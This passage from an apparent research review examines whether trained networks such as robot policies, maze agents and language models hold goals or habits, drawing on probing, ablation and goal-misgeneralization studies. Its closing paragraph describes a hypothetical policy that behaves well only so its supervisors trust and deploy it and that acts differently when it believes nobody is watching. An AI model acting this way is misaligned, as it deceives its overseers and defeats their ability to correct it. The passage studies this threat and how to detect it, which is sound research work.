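|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA, a robot policy | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2, a general image model | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general image and text model | 0.67 | 0.51 |
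| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0, a robot policy | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's own body position | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the best features in both OpenVLA and π0.5 came from the part that processes images. On familiar tasks, OpenVLA's best features came from the seventh layer of its language model.

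Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation-trained policies encode information about success that they were not trained to encode. The comparisons suggest that most of this information comes from the images. DINOv2 and CLIP, which are not robot policies, did almost as well as the best robot policies. Even a random projection, which involves no learning, reached about 70% of the best score on unfamiliar tasks. A plate that is nearly in place looks different from one the robot hasn't touched, and a probe can use that difference whether or not the policy evaluates anything.

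To rule out task identity and elapsed time as explanations, the team compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose labels differed by at least 0.2. Their main π0.5 probe ranked 94% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and ten versions of the probe averaged 92%. This is strong evidence against those two explanations, but the probe could still be detecting visible progress, because after 80 steps the plate may be halfway to its destination in one attempt and untouched in another. The shuffled-label control adds little because it randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as better, so any probe would score about 50%.

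The signal also failed to carry over to unfamiliar tasks in RobotWin, another set of robot tasks. Probes on π0.5's image features had an R² of 0.87 on familiar tasks but −0.85 on unfamiliar ones.

The study's closest test to outcome devaluation kept the image fixed and changed the instruction. If the signal reflected the worth of the outcome the robot was about to achieve, it should usually fall when the instruction is for a different outcome. In one set of 14,080 pairs, the signal was higher with the original instruction only 54% of the time, and a probe trained from a different random seed reversed the average effect. The signal was higher with the original instruction in 91% of pairs for putting wine on a rack, but in only 9% for opening the top drawer. The signal depends on the instruction, but not as consistently as a measure of the outcome's worth would.

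Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to help π0.5 choose its actions. At each decision, the policy proposed 16 action sequences, and a simulator tried the first five actions of each. If any of these trials completed the task, the selector chose the successful sequence with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it put the simulator's reward and the probe score on a common scale, added them, and chose the sequence with the highest total.

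| Task | Policy's default choice | Random choice among 16 | Choice using the probe and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The improvement over random choice was statistically significant for the plate and the wine rack, but there was essentially none for the drawer. The selector also lengthened a push-plate attempt from 22 seconds to about 480.

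These results don't show how much the probe contributed, because the study did not test a selector that used only the simulator's success and reward signals. Even if the results were due entirely to the probe, software outside the network read the signal and made the choice. The experiment therefore shows that the information can be useful, but not that π0.5 uses it when it acts.

### A reward subsystem in language models

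Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, went further and disabled the neurons their probe relied on. The probe, a small nonlinear network, predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly. It was trained by temporal-difference learning, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The team then ranked the model's neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked from the probe's input. With fewer than 1% of the neurons left, the probe predicted success about as well as it did with all of them. The team call these remaining neurons value neurons, by analogy with the brain cells whose role neuroscientists dispute.

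Value neurons predict success only modestly before the model starts its answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, a probe using these neurons ranked a random success above a random failure 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking by question length alone gave 62%, and for one model it did better than the neurons on both sets. Some of the probe's signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. At the end of the answer, in a test on other mathematics questions, the figure was mostly above 80%.

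To test whether the neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set 1% of a layer's neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. They then measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The intact model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons from a next-token probe zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
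| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

In layer 2, zeroing value neurons also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed much less, with one rising by 3.6 points and the other falling by 3.0. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

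Answer length is another possible explanation. If the damage caused a fatal error at one token in a thousand, a five-token answer would avoid such errors 99.5% of the time, but a 500-token solution only 61%. Damage unrelated to reward could then sharply reduce accuracy on mathematics while leaving short factual answers intact.

Xu and colleagues describe their intervention results as preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different neurons. Some of the selected neurons might also have unusually large activations, and zeroing such a neuron could disrupt every later layer, whatever it encodes. In layer 2, zeroing neurons chosen for their unusually large activations did not reduce accuracy on MATH500, which counts against the second explanation for that layer. They also credit an independent, pre-registered replication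 by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

Even without these confounds, the experiment would show only that the model needs the neurons to solve problems, not that it uses them to value an outcome. A model can estimate its chance of a correct answer without that estimate making it pursue correctness. A better test would be to raise or lower the signal without destroying the model's ability, and check whether the model then abandons a promising approach or sticks with a bad one. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future work.

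The signal was probably present before reinforcement learning, because the value neurons in the pretrained model overlapped with those in two versions later trained on rewards. About 28% of the neurons in either model's top 1% were in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

The team also found neurons that track reward prediction errors, meaning changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. Here too, software outside the network made the choice, using these neurons to pick among four candidate paragraphs at each step. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

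A second line of work provides evidence that a general signal of success can influence what a language model writes. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes models that learned to navigate a maze whose contents had no prior good or bad associations. The experimenters extracted one direction in the models' activity for rewarded paths and a nearly opposite one for punished paths. Steering the models along the punishment direction during unrelated tasks produced negative self-reports, excessive backtracking, refusals and uncertainty.

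These effects were present before the maze training and largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning. The signal seems to reflect how well things are going for the model relative to its goals. Like a cached value, it doesn't identify a particular outcome. But a cached value is tied to a particular action, and these effects were much broader.

### Edited goals and plans

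Researchers have had more success redirecting networks trained to navigate mazes and solve puzzles. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a PPO agent from Langosco and colleagues, who also trained the CoinRun agents. During training, the agent earned rewards for reaching a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

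About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels marked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. To test what the 11 channels did, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

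The team could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. This worked better for places near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than changing the activation, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

They also subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference, the "cheese vector", made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding an extra copy had no effect. If the vector encoded how much the agent valued cheese, adding more of it might have made the agent pursue the cheese more strongly. Mini and colleagues found that removing the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

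That makes the experiment hard to interpret as a change in value. An agent with a value-free habit of moving towards visible cheese would also change course if the cheese seemed to move or disappear. The edit changes the situation that triggers the habit, so it does not show whether the agent values the outcome.

In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, experimenters can edit a plan instead of a location. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than ones that received only the board, and their predictions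 improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving.

The team edited the agent's plan in puzzles they built with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

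In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the 96 channels in another network of this design held planned routes. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

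Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the agent's next move by editing the channels directly, which worked better than using probes. For channels that represented the agent's own movements, direct edits worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. They explain that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Training a probe only to predict does not favour activity that causes the behaviour over activity that accompanies it.

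The route channels show that a signal can drive choices, and even resemble value, without measuring expected reward. They behave somewhat like stored values, with positive activity spreading back from the targets, negative activity spreading from obstacles, and the stronger of two competing routes suppressing the weaker. But each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a stored value would be lower on longer routes. The channels' activity is no weaker on those routes. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends connect sooner.

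These results also show that reward training without a built-in model doesn't always produce a habit, since this network constructs and revises plans. But the results don't show whether its plans depend on the current worth of an outcome, because the edits changed the routes while every target remained worth reaching.

### Devaluing an outcome and editing the signal

An experiment to separate the accounts would combine devaluation with a probe and an edit. The experimenter would first train the probe on the network's activity at the junction, using trips with drinks of various values, and then freeze it. Retraining the probe after devaluation would spoil the test, because the probe could learn that scenes with juice now earn nothing even if the network's activity had not changed.

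Next, the experimenter would tell the network through its inputs that juice is worthless, and read the signals for juice and water separately. Only the juice signal should fall. A drop in both might mean that the message had disrupted the network or lowered some general estimate of success.

Finally, the experimenter would edit the juice signal and record which way the agent turns. The table shows how to interpret the main combinations.

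| Juice signal after devaluation | Agent's turn | Effect of editing the signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Right | Raising it brings back the left turn | Goal-directed control |
| Stays high | Left | Lowering it makes the agent turn right | Cached value |
| Falls | Left | None | Value-free repetition |
| Stays high | Left | None | Repetition, or a value stored elsewhere |

To test for an action chunk, the experimenter would devalue the juice after the turn. The signal might then fall while the agent pressed the lever anyway.

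An edit that has no effect is weak evidence unless the same edit has an effect in another case. The maze network represented the cheese's location in many parts of the network, so after one part is changed, the others might still determine its behavior. The experimenter should first show that the edit can change which way the network turns early in training, before any habit has formed.

An edit that changes the agent's behaviour can also mislead. Editing activity that favours turning left will always change the turn if the activity is close to the network's output, even if it is only a habit strength. The experimenter can check for this with the earlier pair of junctions, where the drinks are worth more at one junction than at the other but differ in value by the same amount at both. The edited agent should also still be able to reach the water and drink it. If it wanders instead, the edit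 has probably damaged the network without changing what it values.

No published experiment appears to have combined all these steps. Xu and colleagues removed a signal that predicted success, but did not devalue an outcome. The maze and Sokoban teams edited locations and routes. Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction and read the signal, but did not edit the signal or test whether the robot's behaviour changed with it.

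Much of the missing experiment could use π0.5, the policy that usually finished its old task when Li, Liu and colleagues changed its instruction partway through. Researchers would first need to train a better value probe on attempts paired with both matching and mismatching instructions, labelled by whether the robot completed the instructed task. They could then record the probe's output while the instruction changes. If the output for the old task fell at once but the arm kept moving towards the old bowl, stored value would be an unlikely cause. If it stayed high, researchers could lower the signal to test whether it was keeping the arm on course.

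## What devaluation insensitivity would show about a network's goals

Suppose a network keeps collecting keys after there is nothing left for them to open. It might want keys for their own sake, meaning only that it chooses actions because it predicts they will bring keys, whatever the keys are good for. It could also be acting on an old cached value, repeating what training made likely, or finishing a chunked action sequence that it began while keys were still useful.

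A devaluation test can make an agent look habitual when it is pursuing something it still wants. If an agent wants keys for their own sake, removing the chests doesn't make the keys less valuable to it, so it keeps collecting them, like the people who went on pressing for a snack they still liked. With rats, an experimenter can check whether the pellets have lost their value by offering them directly and seeing whether the animals still eat them. A network has no separate act of eating, so its collecting is the only behaviour that could show whether it still values keys.

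The explanations differ in what they predict elsewhere and in what would stop the collecting.

| Why the network keeps collecting | In a new situation | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| It wants keys | Finds new means of getting keys, and gives up other rewards for them | Training in which spare keys cost reward; news that the chests are gone changes nothing |
| Cached value | Collects keys where the scene resembles one in which keys paid | Enough unrewarded trips to lower the stored value |
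| Value-free repetition | Collects keys where it has often done so before | Practice at something else, such as demonstrations of leaving keys alone |
| Action chunk | Finishes the current sequence, then chooses again | Shorter sequences or more frequent observations |

A wrong diagnosis could make things worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a policy that plans using a learned world model and a biased learned reward model. Improving the world model would make the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently.

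### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues, who reported the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, also reported a case much like this one in 2022, using a set-up that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless.

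The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it went to the corner of the screen that displays the keys already collected and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick those up. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The agent can't have been running an action chunk, because its network received only the current screen, had no memory and produced one action at a time. A cached value could explain its behavior but isn't needed to, since a PPO actor selects actions without using the critic's output. In this agent, though, the actor and critic shared the layers that process the image.

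The agent reached keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a fixed series of turns. But it had trained on 100,000 different mazes, and a tendency to move towards any visible key would carry over to new mazes about as well as a desire for keys would.

The agent's trips to the inventory display are at most weak evidence that it is responding to the look of a key. Such a response would produce these trips, whereas an agent with the goal of getting keys would make them only if it mistook the display for part of the maze. The evidence is weak because the agent may have made that mistake, and without a memory it could not have discovered it.

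The agent kept collecting keys after it had enough because it had never needed to learn when to stop. In training, one more key had always opened one more chest, so the network never had to compare the keys it held with the chests that remained. That would be true whether it ended up with a desire, a stored value or a habit.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment in a simpler maze and found the same failure. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They tracked how many keys the agent was carrying, since any more than 3 were surplus. Agents trained in the ordinary way collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys.

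They also prove that a few such mazes may not be enough. If scores run from 0 to 1 and surplus-key mazes make up a fraction α of training, a policy that fails completely on those mazes loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible score can therefore leave the failure in place. A detour for a spare key also loses little reward unless time runs out first. With the discount factor of 0.999 that both teams used, a 20-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by only about 2%.

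One remedy is to choose training mazes on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The experimenters' strongest version of this method worked even when only one in 100,000 mazes in the original supply had surplus keys, provided they calculated the best score exactly. It did worse than ordinary training when they estimated that score from the agent's past scores. These results don't show why the agent collects keys, since further training on reward should correct the behavior whether it comes from a desire for keys, a cached value or a reward-trained habit.

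Two related experiments come closer to a devaluation test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had seen the monsters disappear during training. Once they were gone, it picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Shah and colleagues place the first agent's behaviour somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are around, which is hard to describe as a single goal.

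Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a maze and told it what keys and doors do. When the maze had a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the exit and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the exit in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% in matching mazes without a key. The experimenters hadn't trained the model on these mazes, so reward for keys in this task can't explain why it went for them. The tendency may come from text in which keys are usually worth picking up.

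### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues wanted a formal way to tell an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has merely broken down. They adapted a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two ways of predicting a system's movements. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If the two start out equally likely, then after observing a trajectory τ,

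P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / (P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device))

The likelihood of the agent description is an average over many possible goals, and the likelihood of the device description is an average over many possible devices. In the original experiments, the system moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. The agent description was about 940 times as likely as the device description when the system went straight to a balloon, but the device description was hundreds of millions of times as likely as the agent description when the system ran in circles.

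Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of trajectory in a 20 × 20 grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the trajectories that led efficiently to the goal's former location. For trajectories that wandered at random until they happened on a familiar path, the probability was 0.07. The test therefore separates competent pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. But the researchers scripted these trajectories. They did not run the test on the network that collected keys, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

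The test also can't distinguish wanting from habit. A policy could store one move for every square, each pointing along the shortest path to the old goal. It would make the same moves whatever lay at the end, without predicting any outcome. Its trajectories would match those of a planner heading for the same square, so both must get the same score.

Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence, pointing out that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is naturally described in terms of goals even when it runs without search. In their view, whether something is an agent depends partly on the observer's prior knowledge and on which description the observer can use more efficiently. For a psychologist, a high score means that naming a goal predicts the behaviour well in the situations observed.

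### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule also shows that insensitivity is only weak evidence about which explanation is right. An explanation's probability after a test is proportional to its probability before the test multiplied by the probability of the result if that explanation is true. With the invented numbers below, all four explanations start at 25%. In one test, the network keeps collecting keys after they become useless. In another, the experimenter blocks the usual way to a key, and the network immediately reaches the key by a route it has never used.

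| Explanation | Chance of ignoring devaluation | Probability after that result | Chance of taking a new route | Probability after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants keys | 0.95 | 28% | 0.80 | 82% |
| Cached value | 0.90 | 27% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Repetition | 0.90 | 27% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Chunk | 0.60 | 18% | 0.05 | 3% |

Insensitivity raises the probability of wanting only from 25% to 28%, because nearly every explanation predicts it. The chunk gets a lower figure because it predicts insensitivity only when the outcome falls inside the sequence. The new route raises the probability of wanting to 82%. (This assumes that, for each explanation, the two results are independent.)

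How strongly a new route suggests wanting depends on how varied the training was. Langosco and colleagues' agent took a new route in every test maze, but its training had been so varied that a habit of approaching keys would also have produced new routes. If cached values and repetition each had a 0.60 chance of producing the new route, the probability that the agent wanted the keys would reach only 41%.

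A better test would require the agent to get the key in a new way. Suppose the agent starts some training mazes with a key in hand and learns to press a switch that opens a gate in front of a chest. Later it finds a spare key behind a closed gate. An agent whose goal is to get keys can combine what it has learned about switches and keys, and press the switch on the first trial. The experimenter would also need a maze with nothing behind the gate, to check whether the agent just presses every switch it sees.

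This fits the definition of an agent that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts from Kenton and others. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently.

### What counts as having a goal

Researchers disagree about whether they need such a test before they can say that a network has a goal. Shah and colleagues think behaviour is enough. Under their definition, a network's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the network performs the corresponding task well there, even if it has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to pursue it. This definition applies to any kind of learning system and picks out the failures that can do the most harm, in which a system competently does the wrong thing.

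The definition commits Shah and colleagues to little, as one of their examples shows. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they next asked for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. On the repetition account, Gopher was continuing the pattern in its context. Both descriptions fit the transcript, but they predict different behaviour if, say, Gopher could get the user to answer a question only by some unfamiliar means.

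In principle, behaviour could settle such disagreements. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that an observer who can design an agent's environments can identify its goal, given strong assumptions such as perfect generalisation to new environments. They doubt that these assumptions hold for language-model agents, and add that an agent that fails to reach a goal through incompetence looks like one that doesn't have the goal.

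Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a much stricter standard, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches through outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do that. They distinguish the objective that a network appears to pursue from the one it uses in its own search, which they call the mesa-objective. By this standard, the surplus keys are evidence only of an apparent objective. Langosco and colleagues agree that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimization.

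Requiring search matters in practice because a network that chooses its actions by searching with its own objective should keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations. But Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

Ngo and colleagues take a position in between. They say a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the policy favours. The prediction and the goal can be implicit in the network's weights, so a network without a built-in planner can qualify. This definition is close to the psychologist's definition of goal-directed action, and continuing to collect keys is not enough to meet it. They describe the key-collecting as goal-directed behaviour, but say it is an open question to what extent model-free policies plan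 in this way. The Sokoban network that built and revised its own routes is some evidence that they can.

The difference between a habit and a goal matters beyond mazes because many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, much as a maze may require it to collect keys. Training could therefore reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself. A network with only a habit of acquiring them would do so in familiar settings, whereas one with that goal would look for new ways to get more.

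In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes a different inference, that an agent trained on reward must be seeking reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and bin it. There is no particular reason for training to strengthen thoughts about reward, which the agent may never have had. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

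The key-collecting agent fits this argument, since surplus keys brought it no reward. But the argument applies whether training built a desire for keys or a response to the sight of them. Turner's examples include both simple rules for grabbing rubbish and agents that intelligently steer towards a future without the rubbish.

According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of this disagreement is about scope, since a later note limits Turner's essay to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent outside that scope, PlaNet, which simulates many sequences of actions and chooses among them by the reward that a learned model predicts. Language models are a harder case even under policy-gradient training, because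 they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different questions. The behavioural definition is enough to predict whether a network will hoard keys in mazes like the test mazes. Predicting what it will do when given new tools, or whether a message about the chests will stop the hoarding, requires knowing how it chooses its actions.

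### When a network does respond to devaluation

If the agent stops collecting keys as soon as the last chest is gone, that is good evidence against a rigid habit, but it doesn't show that the agent has the goal its developer intended.

The agent may have no goal. If chests sometimes ran out during training, it could have learned a direct rule to ignore keys when no chests are visible. Following this rule would make the agent look sensitive to an outcome's worth, even though it need not predict any outcome. The experimenter has to rule this out by devaluing the keys in a way that never occurred in training.

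A goal-directed agent may still be pursuing something that merely accompanied the intended outcome. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If the experimenter removes the red door, both kinds of agent stop going there, so both pass the test. The experimenter can distinguish them only by changing one feature at a time, for example by painting the door blue and putting a red object somewhere else.

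The same problem affects the agent at the junction. If the agent gets a message that the left lever no longer delivers anything, it will turn right whether it wants the juice or the red cup the juice always came in. If the juice is spoiled but the cup is still there, an agent that wants the cup will keep turning left and appear to act from habit. Sensitivity therefore shows only that the devaluation removed or spoiled something the agent was pursuing.

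The most worrying case is an agent that behaves well because it expects good behaviour to serve some other goal. Ngo and colleagues describe how a policy that understands its own training and plans far enough ahead may earn high reward so that its supervisors trust and deploy it, and so that training leaves its goals unchanged. Such a policy would probably do very well on a devaluation test. If it were told that its supervisors no longer wanted juice, it would switch to water at once, because their approval serves its other goal. An experimenter could distinguish it from a policy that values good behaviour for its own sake only by devaluing the supervisors' approval, for instance by giving the policy convincing evidence that nobody will see or act on its choice.
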